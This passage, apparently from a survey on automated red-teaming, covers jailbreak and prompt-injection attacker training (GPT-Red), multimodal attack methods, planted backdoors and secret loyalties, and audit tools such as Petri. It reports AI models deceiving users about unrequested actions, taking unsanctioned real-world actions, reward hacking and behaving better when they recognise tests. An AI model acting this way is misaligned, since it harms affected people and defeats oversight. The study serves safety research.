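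The rewards differ for other kinds of attack. In direct prompt injections, where the attacker writes a message that conflicts with a higher-priority rule, a program usually checks whether the defender broke the rule, and the rewards are often zero-sum. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it.

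The validity checks described earlier keep the attacker within the threat model, which also bars it from altering the user's standing instructions to the agent. A replacement image must keep the information needed for the user's task. Wallace and colleagues call the checks highly effective, but they base this on qualitative inspection, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. The query tool gives GPT-Red information about the defender that few outsiders could obtain.

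### Self-play against frozen attackers

Before the main run, Wallace and colleagues tested self-play on a smaller scale, with a helpful-only model as the attacker and a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. The success rate of attacks repeatedly rose as the attacker found a new approach and fell as the defender learned to resist that approach. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks later. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had not simply replaced old skills with new ones.

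*GPT-Red* compares defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen prompted model, the same kind of model with a tool for testing its attacks on the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender trained by self-play became robust fastest and had the best final result on held-out direct injections. This is the paper's clearest evidence that training the attacker benefits the defender, but it covers only one kind of attack, and self-play takes extra compute to train the attacker.

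### The effect on GPT-5.6

According to the post *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 was therefore not a defender in GPT-Red's training, and it learned from an attacker that had stopped changing. Self-play made that attacker stronger, but GPT-5.6 could still overfit to its attacks, so the held-out tests are very important.

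In one held-out test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out test, and 89% in the best case. The tests were deliberately hard, and grading errors keep some scores below 100%, but a substantial number of attacks still succeeded.

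The results were better in an exercise that used scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks, but its average success rate per attempt fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. Even a 4% rate would be a problem if an attacker could keep trying, since 20 independent attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success. After one grading error was corrected, GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest, but those were a fixed set from 2025.

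The largest improvement was on fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the injected text imitates the defender's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had already been trained to prioritise instructions from trusted sources, but without attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 is newer and differs in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from training against GPT-Red.

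In its post on GPT-Red, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Sol is the flagship of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the other two may be less robust. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests, which suggests that GPT-5.6 avoided the side effect that La Malfa and colleagues measured in smaller models. Most of the evidence for GPT-5.6's robustness comes from tests against the attacker that supplied its training data, or against closely related ones.

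### The claim of a flywheel

Wallace and colleagues believe they have started a "flywheel", in which a strong attacker makes the next model more robust, and that model provides better training for the next attacker. The first half of this cycle has good support. Trained attackers produced better defenders than frozen attackers did in the smaller experiment, and successive OpenAI models became more robust as the company used stronger attackers to train them.

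There is less evidence that more robust defenders lead to better attackers. Later attackers improved within a single self-play run, but OpenAI also increased the compute for each new attacker, and GPT-Red started from a newer, more capable model than was available for its predecessors. Either change could produce a better attacker even if defenders had not become more robust. *GPT-Red* presents the next round of the cycle as an expectation.

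Greater robustness in the defender doesn't automatically give the attacker a better training signal, and a very robust defender may even give it a worse one. If an attacker's attempts succeed 0.05% of the time, more than 99% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. GPT-Red can work around this by refining an attack over many queries and by training against weaker defenders as well, and a new attacker might begin with a higher success rate. A direct test would be to train two attackers from the same model with the same compute, one with GPT-5.6 among its defenders and one without, and compare them on models that neither had seen.

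## Image generators as attackers and as targets

Apart from GPT-Red's occasional pictures, the attackers described so far produce text. Image generators can also attack models that read images. The altered photographs of 2013 and 2014 relied on pixel changes that a camera would almost never produce. A generator can instead draw an ordinary scene that a classifier gets wrong, such as a fly on a flower. Such a scene can also be described in words, which helps the developer identify what to fix.

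### Finding errors in an image classifier

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, combined two existing models, the image generator Imagen and the captioning model Flamingo. Their main target was ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The search needs only black-box access and works as follows:

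1. The generator draws many pictures of one known label, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. The classifier labels the pictures, and the share it gets wrong is the base rate. An error counts only if the classifier's top three answers all miss both the true label and its close relatives.
3. The captioning model describes the misclassified pictures in short sentences, one of which might be "it is on a yellow flower".
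4. The generator draws new pictures from the original prompt plus the caption.
5. The classifier labels the new pictures. The caption describes a weakness if the error rate exceeds the base rate.
6. The system tries each sentence alone and drops adjectives, which might shorten the caption to "it is on a flower".

In symbols, the search looks for a caption z such that

P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y),

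where x is a generated picture, y is its intended label and f(x) is the classifier's answer.

For their main examples, Wiles and colleagues picked three labels at random, chose one wrong answer for each by hand, and then used the search to find the descriptions.

| Label and wrong answer | Description found | This wrong answer | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, snow leopard | Green background | 0.00022% to 0.0032% | 0.11% to 0.64% |
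| Fly, bee | On a flower | 0.0014% to 0.72% | 0.48% to 4.11% |
| Crayfish, chainlink fence | In a net | 0.00047% to 1.73% | 0.93% to 6.31% |

Putting the fly on a flower made the classifier about 500 times as likely to answer "bee". The researchers sampled until they had 20 such errors, which took 1.4 million pictures of flies but only 2,800 of flies on flowers. The increase is so large partly because the classifier very rarely mistook a fly for a bee without the flower. Errors of all kinds rose only ninefold. Two stronger classifiers had the same weakness to a lesser degree, with "bee" errors rising by factors of 114 and 13.5.

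These rates show which scenes are harder, but they don't estimate how often the classifier fails in use. It misclassified 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 0.48% of the generated ones, probably because the generator tends to draw typical, easy flies. For the same reason, the search can miss unusual scenes. When the researchers chose a scene themselves, Persian cats walking in snow, the overall error rate was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for the green background that the search had found.

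### Whether the errors occur in real photographs

Wiles and colleagues checked their results with other generators. The classifier labeled none of DALL·E 2's 30 images of flies as bees, but it labeled nine of the 30 images of flies on flowers as bees. They then collected 30 photographs from each of four Google image searches. Adding "on flower" to the search for flies raised the number of photographs misclassified as bees from zero to two, and adding "in net" to the search for crayfish raised the number misclassified as chainlink fences from zero to four.

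A larger test covered 36 more pairs of a label and a wrong answer, with up to 100 photographs per search and five copies of ResNet-50. For 30 of the pairs, the expected error never appeared, with or without the description. For the other six, the description made the error more common. The classifiers mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, for example, but 10.3% of flying robins.

The researchers suggest that they had too few photographs. This could explain why the rare errors were missing from the photographs, since an error with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 of them. It can't explain why the common errors were missing too. ResNet-50 labelled 42% of the generated white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs and 75% of the generated envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, yet it made neither error on the photographs. Either the photographs didn't match the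 descriptions, or these weaknesses are specific to generated pictures.

### When the generator is wrong

The main objection to this kind of test is that a generated picture may not match its label. A generator asked for a fly on a flower might draw a bee, and the test would count the classifier's correct answer as an error. In a real example from Wiles and colleagues, a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced a lemon but no visible saltshaker.

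To measure how often the generator draws the wrong object, the researchers generated ten pictures for each of 200 labels and inspected them. The wrong object appeared in 3.95% of the pictures, and in 1.45% it was not closely related to the right one. They concluded that the generator is generally reliable. But 1.45% is higher than all three base rates in the table, so a generator with that error rate could account for every base-rate error. The average probably overstates the problem for flies, since it includes porcupines, which the generator consistently drew wrong. However, the inspection covered only labels, not the descriptions found by the search, and a phrase like "on a flower" might make the generator draw a bee instead of a fly. The photographs are therefore better evidence for the fly and crayfish errors than the inspection is.

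Generated images can give misleading test results even when they are correctly labelled. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to test a classifier on plates in grass, and its accuracy was only 2%. The generated plates were almost all empty, while those in ImageNet usually hold food, so the low accuracy may have been due to the missing food rather than the grass.

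The researchers separated the two causes with Textual Inversion, which learns a new "word" from a set of example pictures without changing the generator's weights. On images generated with a word learned from ImageNet's plates, accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates in grass and 6% for empty plates. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, to confirm that emptiness was the problem. A developer who relied on the first test would have collected picnic photographs, which would not have fixed the weakness.

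Vendrow and colleagues also filtered their pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. A picture had to match both its label and the intended change. In a separate check, crowdworkers looked at grids of pictures and marked those that showed a given object or change. They marked filtered pictures more often than unfiltered ones. However, a strict filter can hide a classifier's real weaknesses. The researchers set the label threshold at a level that a fifth of ImageNet's real validation photographs would fail, and those may include the unusual views on which a classifier is most likely to make mistakes.

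### Searching combinations of attributes

In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues listed the attributes to test in advance instead of deriving them from errors. Their target was a dog classifier with over 99% accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs. They varied the weather, location, time of day, viewpoint and the dog's colour, which gave 1,032 combinations after they removed impossible ones such as sunshine at night. Generating 50 usable pictures of every combination took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or about 12 minutes per combination.

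Bayesian optimisation reduces the testing required by using earlier results to choose what to test next. It first tests a few random combinations of attributes and fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's accuracy from them. It then uses the model to find the combination most likely to give a lower accuracy than any tested so far, tests it, adds the result to its data and fits the model again.

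Because Le Coz and colleagues had already tested every combination, they could check how quickly the search found the worst tenth, 103 in all. They report in one place that it found them all after testing about 40% of the combinations, and in another that it needed about 300 tests, or 29%. Testing the same number at random would have found only 29% to 40% of them. A genetic algorithm came second. Combinatorial testing, a standard software method that tries to cover every pair or triple of attribute values, did little better than chance.

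The prediction model adds up a separate effect for each attribute value. This works well if a dark scene and an odd viewpoint each make the dog harder to recognise, but it can miss two attributes that are harmless separately and cause errors only in combination. As with the grid in Rainbow Teaming, the search also can't find a weakness in an attribute that nobody listed.

Le Coz and colleagues kept a picture only if CLIP matched it to its own prompt more closely than to any of the other 1,031. For some prompts, they had to generate hundreds of pictures to get 50 that passed. Even so, nearly all the pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night were cartoons. The filter doesn't specifically screen out cartoons, because none of the prompts mentions style.

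### Predicting a robot's failures

Testing robots is slower, because someone has to set up each scene and run the trial. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures from edited images instead. They targeted two policies (models that turn camera images into movements) for a robot arm that picks up objects. Each policy succeeded about 65% of the time in familiar conditions.

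The RoboART method uses the image generator Imagen 3 to edit photographs from the robot's cameras, for example by turning the light blue or adding a person near the table. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compares four versions of each edit and picks the best, or rejects them all if none shows the requested change. RoboART measures how far the chosen picture is from the policy's training pictures in the policy's internal representation, and flags it as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the flagged share of familiar pictures equals the usual failure rate, about 35%. The flagged share of edited pictures is the predicted failure rate for the new condition, so if RoboART flags 80 of 100 pictures with blue light, it predicts that the robot will fail 80% of the time in blue light.

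The researchers then ran more than 500 real trials in 12 changed conditions. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres raised one policy's failure rate from about 35% to about 90%, while a person standing near the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table's height would matter much more. Across the 12 conditions, the average gap between predicted and measured failure rates was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

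Each measured rate comes from only 20 or so trials. If the true rate is near 50%, the measured rate will differ from it by about nine points on average through chance alone, so the predictions for the first policy were about as accurate as this experiment could show. The predictions for the second policy were clearly worse and depended more on the detector's settings, which a user without real trials for comparison wouldn't know how to choose.

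Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of extra training data in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to perform worst. After retraining, the policy's success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. They compared the retrained policy only with the original, so it is unclear whether data from three randomly chosen conditions would have helped as much. RoboART can't detect a change that leaves the picture the same, such as a heavier object.

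### Generators that render another model's idea

Vision-language models read pictures and text together, so an attacker can put part of an attack into a picture. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, distinguishes attacks that use a generator only to render a picture from attacks that also use its internal workings to strengthen the attack. Only two of the ten papers on vision-language models in its catalogue describe attacks of the second kind.

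In IDEATOR, a vision-language model proposes an attack and an image generator draws the picture for it, in a black-box loop much like PAIR's. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that it succeeded 94% of the time against MiniGPT-4, with an average of 5.34 queries. Its success rate was 46% against GPT-4o and 20% against Claude 3.5. The generator only draws what the vision-language model proposes, so a better generator would help only if the target had trouble reading the pictures.

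Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, also use the generator as a tool, but they automate the choice of strategy. A language model maintains a tree with broad ideas as branches and specific strategies as leaves. Before refining a strategy, it checks whether the strategy's success rate exceeds

max(0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1),

where N is the number of strategies so far, up to a maximum of 15. The bar is 24% when there are six strategies and 10% from the twelfth onwards. If no strategy with refinements left clears the bar, the model invents a new one. A second component carries out each strategy with 11 tools, which include an image generator and an image editor as well as simple operations such as rotating or joining pictures.

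A generated picture, like a prompt in Rainbow Teaming's grid, may not follow the strategy it is supposed to test, so its label can be wrong. TreeTeaming uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture and text carry out the strategy. If the check is accurate, each strategy's success rate better reflects how well that strategy works.

TreeTeaming's success rate on 500 harmful questions averaged 89.5% across 12 vision-language models, including 87.6% against GPT-4o and 61.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MML, an attack with one fixed strategy, did better against GPT-4o (97.8%) but never succeeded against two weaker models. These results are a good argument for searching over strategies, although some of TreeTeaming's success came from revising each attack up to five times in response to the target's reply.

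### Generators tuned for the attack

An attacker can also change the generator's weights, for example through reinforcement learning. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. The attacker can treat each step as an action and reward the steps according to how the target responds to the finished picture.

Wang and Ma (2026), in *RedDiffuser*, tuned Stable Diffusion in this way. They gave LLaVA, an open-weight vision-language model, the beginning of a hostile sentence and a picture, and asked it to continue the sentence. First, Gemini searched for a promising image prompt, revising it for as long as the continuations became more toxic. The researchers then trained the generator with the reward

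R = toxicity + λ · alignment.

A classifier scores the toxicity of LLaVA's continuation. The alignment score measures how closely LLaVA's description of the picture matches the image prompt, which makes the generator less likely to produce unrelated pictures.

In *STARE*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward against a later version of LLaVA, but trained a prompt editor and the generator together with GRPO. The table shows the share of continuations that a classifier rated toxic, with each tuned generator at its best alignment weight.

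| Input to LLaVA | RedDiffuser, training prompts | RedDiffuser, held-out prompts | STARE, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.0% | 70.5% | 5.2% |
| Text and an ordinary generated picture | 55.7% | 76.6% | 11.2% |
| Improved prompt, original generator | 64.1% | 77.6% | 22.0% |
| Improved prompt, tuned generator | 68.7% | 79.5% | 31.4% |

The rates for RedDiffuser and STARE aren't comparable, because Wang and Ma used a subset of prompts known to draw toxic replies. In RedDiffuser, tuning the generator added less than two percentage points on held-out prompts, and most of the gain over text alone came from adding any picture at all. Tuning added about nine points in STARE.

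Mao and colleagues report a 68% improvement over earlier methods, but this compares STARE with ART, which can't change the generator's weights. A simpler reinforcement-learning method with the same access as STARE reached 27.8%, and STARE beat it by 3.5 points at the best alignment weight and 0.7 at the worst.

Both attacks transferred to other models. Wang and Ma report that, compared with text-only inputs, RedDiffuser's pictures raised the toxic share from 15% to 42% for Llama 3.2 Vision and from 76% to 81% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. They did not compare these results with ordinary pictures, which might have had much the same effect. Mao and colleagues made that comparison against GPT-5.4, where STARE reached 13.6%, the simpler method 12.1% and ordinary generated pictures 4.8%. Pictures tuned against one model therefore also work on a newer one, although less than half as often as on the original.

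Wang and Ma also put two safety filters in front of LLaVA and trained a version of RedDiffuser with the filters in place. The share of pictures that led to toxic replies rose from 37.5% for ordinary pictures to 69.4% for tuned ones, but the share that passed both filters also rose, from 50.0% to 94.5%. Among the pictures that passed, about 75% of the ordinary ones and 73% of the tuned ones led to toxic replies. The whole gain therefore came from getting more pictures past the filters. Some of it may not be due to the tuning, because the researchers also had Gemini replace prompts whose pictures the filters kept blocking.

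STARE also provides evidence about when a picture becomes harmful. Mao and colleagues disabled the generator's updates during either the early or the late steps. Disabling the early updates reduced identity-based attacks by 62% and threats by 58% but left insults almost unchanged. Disabling the late updates reduced insults by 35% and obscenity by 33% but hardly affected threats. Early steps settle a picture's overall content and later steps settle its details, so a defence that inspects only one stage would probably miss some kinds of harm. The ordinary generator showed this pattern only weakly.

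GPT-Red uses its image generator for prompt injection. Its replacement pictures must keep the information needed for the user's task, because GPT-Red could otherwise interfere with the task just by leaving it out.

### Attacks on image generators

An image generator becomes the target when someone tries to get a forbidden picture from it. The attacker model writes a prompt, the generator produces a picture, and the judge assesses that picture instead of text. ART, the system that STARE used for comparison, was built for this purpose. One language model guides its search and another writes the prompts. DiffZOO also changes the prompt, but it uses repeated queries to estimate which changes will help. Neither system needs access to the generator's weights.

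Mao and colleagues adapted ART and DiffZOO to attack LLaVA through generated pictures. ART reached a rate of 18.6% and DiffZOO 17.2%, compared with 11.2% for ordinary pictures. Prompt search developed against a generator can therefore also help attack a model that reads the generator's pictures. The rates don't measure how often either method gets a generator to produce a forbidden picture, which was the methods' original task.

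Some image generators redraw a picture supplied by the user, following a text instruction, and the picture itself can carry an attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who trained one generator to subtly alter the supplied picture so that another would produce sexual or otherwise unsafe images, even when the instruction was harmless. This is a jailbreak if the user alters the picture, but it is closer to a prompt injection if the user unknowingly downloads an altered picture from a website. In that case, a filter that checks only the user's instruction would not detect the attack.

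## Auditor models that look for unspecified misbehaviour

All the searches described so far looked for a failure defined in advance, such as a harmful reply, an injected action or a wrong label. An auditor model starts with only a situation or a broad concern, such as whether the target will deceive the people it works for. It gives the target opportunities to misbehave, and a judge looks for anything troubling in the transcript. This can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, but when an audit finds nothing, it is hard to know which failures it has ruled out.

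### Petri

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An audit works as follows:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation or concern.
2. The auditor invents the details, including the target's system prompt, the users and the tools.
3. The target starts work. The auditor plays the users and makes up the result of every tool call.
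4. The auditor reads each reply and decides how to continue. It can also return to an earlier turn and try something else.
5. The judge reads the whole transcript and scores it on many dimensions, such as deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse and taking drastic action without being asked.

Suppose the seed is to test whether the homework assistant admits its mistakes. The auditor might play a pupil, invent a tool for recording marks, and have the tool show that the assistant has given another pupil the wrong mark. The judge would check whether the assistant tells anyone. The judge might also notice that the assistant flattered the pupil, although flattery wasn't part of the seed.

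For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, two auditor models each ran 181 seeds against every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from different companies scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, repeatedly taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. A single-message test would probably have missed this, since the deception came only after a follow-up question.

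The current version, Petri 3.0, lets users change the auditor and target components separately. It came out in May 2026, when Anthropic transferred development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists over 170 built-in seeds.

### Bloom and Transluce's investigators

Petri looks for many kinds of misconduct in whatever situations its seeds describe. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from one behaviour that a researcher names, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it occurs and how severe it is. Gupta and colleagues published results for four behaviours on 16 models. Bloom's scores correlated strongly with the team's own labels and reliably separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. Petri 3.0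 now includes Bloom, so a user can find a suspicious behaviour with Petri and measure it with Bloom.

Bloom can be inefficient when a behaviour is rare. *BLOOM-WILT* attributes this to a lack of optimisation pressure, meaning that generating more scenarios doesn't by itself push the target towards the behaviour.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, instead trains a model to write the prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* uses supervised learning and then DPO to train investigator models that take a description of a behaviour and write varied prompts to elicit it. Later investigators use reinforcement learning to find realistic prompts. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, the lab also developed the propensity bound, a lower bound on how often a target shows a behaviour.

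A standard inequality shows how prompts from a trained investigator can give such a bound. Let p be the distribution of ordinary prompts, q the investigator's distribution, and s(x) the chance that prompt x elicits the behaviour. The overall rate P on ordinary prompts then satisfies

log P ≥ E_q[log s(x)] − KL(q ‖ p).

If every prompt from the investigator works half the time and the KL term is 10, P is at least 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 44,000. Random testing would need tens of thousands of prompts to find a behaviour that rare. The true rate may be much higher, because the investigator may have missed other prompts that work.

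*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which reports Transluce's latest results, is a public catalogue of over 1,300 behaviour patterns in six open-weight models. The researchers used two search methods, one that evolves prompts using the target's internals and one that generates and tests prompts in large numbers. The patterns range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Some patterns appear in 1% of replies to the prompts that elicit them, and others in almost all. All of them come from single prompts, so the catalogue can't include failures that develop over a conversation, such as Grok 4's deception.

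### Models with planted flaws

An ordinary audit can't show how many failures it missed, so researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask an auditor to find it.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four human teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, using attacks on its behaviour, analysis of its training data and tools for reading its internal states. A human team can audit the same model this way only once, because afterwards its members know the objective.

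In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an agent that can repeat the exercise. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

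| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
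| Steering the target's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool, the agent failed 42% of the time, although it knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses. A stronger agent might do better. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

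Petri's transcripts helped the agent recognise some behaviours but made it worse at recognising others. With the transcripts, its success at recognising models that defer to users who are wrong rose from 17 to 41 of 64 audits, while its success at recognising models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and many of their questions were about ideas from those summaries, such as self-preservation.

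Narrower flaws are much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to encourage extreme, harmful actions that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of that kind. The flaw appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition. Fixed audit prompts never revealed the flaw to auditors who didn't know the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When auditors knew the name, the best method found the flaw in 17% of attempts.

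Petri did no better without the name. Its judges gave the flawed models about the same scores as untrained ones, and Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts and confirmed that the flaw hadn't appeared. The auditor had failed to create a situation that would bring out the flaw, so a better judge would not have helped. A language model that checked samples of the training data could identify harmful examples, so a developer who can inspect that data has an advantage over an outside auditor.

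A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), researchers planted a flaw that made a model write insecure code when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. A blind auditor read 36 outputs and decided whether the model had a hidden policy. It reported one in all ten runs on the flawed model and in nine of ten on a clean one. If half of all models had such a flaw, a positive report from this auditor would raise the probability that a model was flawed from 50% to only 53%. Comparing each model's behaviour on matched tasks, with and without other agents, distinguished the two models better.

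These rates may not apply to flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours may be easier to find because narrow training changes only a small part of a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that results depend on how researchers planted the flaw.

### Audits in system cards

Leading labs now report automated audits in system cards, the documents they publish about testing new models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour compared with an Opus model. Such a comparison is a reasonable use of an audit because both models undergo the same kind of test and many of the auditor's weaknesses affect both.

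Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also cites the company's alignment assessments as evidence for a broader claim, that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across many situations. That claim depends much more on what the auditor could have missed.

Misconduct can come to light in a test with another purpose. In a recent case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. To find this in a fully simulated audit, an auditor would have had to anticipate the opportunity for these actions and then simulate the internet convincingly.

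### Findings that follow from the seed

An auditor's results depend heavily on its seeds, which describe the situations people ask it to create. Anthropic says in the Petri 2.0 post that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out each behaviour, and that this number is "largely arbitrary". Adding 20 seeds about deception would probably raise a model's average deception score even if the model hadn't changed.

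The information given to the auditor also has a large effect. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. They ran about 20 audits per condition for each of four pairs of auditor and target. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, the score rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of this increase came from the benchmark's abstract, a description of how models cheat that they had included with the transcripts. But the effect disappeared when they described the same behaviour differently.

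A strong enough seed can also produce the behaviour in a model without the flaw. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's name and the triggering condition, the smallest flawed model showed the behaviour in 40% of audits, while its untrained version produced similar replies in 70%. Without that comparison, the audit would have seemed to confirm a secret loyalty.

Two audits from the same seed may not test the same thing. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri generates a different setting each time, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the score came from the target or the scenario.

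### Errors by the judge

Inconsistencies in a setting the auditor improvises can also lead to errors by the judge. For example, the auditor's mark book might show a B for a pupil's essay and, two turns later, a C for the same essay. A homework assistant that reports the C is accurately reporting the latest entry, but the judge may classify the report as deception because of the earlier B.

Searches also tend to find cases the judge gets wrong. The first version of one of Transluce's judges counted advice to put ice on the skin as recommending self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues fixed such errors by having people label the transcripts the search found, then revising the judge's instructions until its labels matched the human labels. In the secret-loyalty experiment, a judge agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false alarms.

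An audit that fails to run can be mistaken for one that found no misconduct. In one of Slater and colleagues' runs, the auditor wrote its tool calls as plain text, so no audit took place and the target received the lowest possible score for misconduct. Their three judges agreed only moderately on the other audits, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement can also be misleading if the judges share a blind spot. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluators, which come largely from the same model family as the target.

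### Targets that recognise the test

If a target behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports that test awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes, come from an investigator model that examines the target's internal states and a judge that scores the evidence. The target may also have recognised tests in some of the other 57% of transcripts without this visibly affecting a choice.

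Suppose a model never misbehaves in 362 independent audits, the number per target in Petri 2.0. If all the audits are informative, the upper 95% confidence limit on its misconduct rate in such situations is 0.8%. If 43% are uninformative about ordinary use because the model recognises them as tests, 206 remain and the limit rises to 1.4%. This modest increase assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises exactly the situations in which it would otherwise misbehave, the audits set no limit on misconduct in those situations.

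The evidence so far suggests that the effect is smaller than this worst case. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misconduct then became modestly more common in audits, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic also reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour. The effect is also uncertain in the AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

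Reading the target's reasoning does not reliably show whether it knows it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Petri 2.0's realism improvements reduced test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but that figure counts only awareness the models stated.

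Researchers are therefore replacing invented details with real ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The win rate of its transcripts in a realism test rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in reward hacking. *Petri Dish*, an add-on from Meridian Labs, runs the target inside the same software that its real users have. The method in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues a recorded coding session.

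More realism can make a low score harder to interpret. Slater and colleagues found that giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the reward-hacking score in both pairs where it was high enough to fall, in one of them from 4.8 to 1.3. The target may have behaved better in a realistic setting, or the codebase may have limited which scenarios the auditor could choose. After the improvements in Petri 2.0, some targets took less drastic action because they overlooked temptations that the auditor had hidden among routine details.

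Some clues that a target is being tested are part of the test itself. For example, an auditor has to give a target unusual authority to find out whether it abuses it, and a capable target may recognise the test from that alone.

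## Why attackers repeat themselves and how to keep attacks varied

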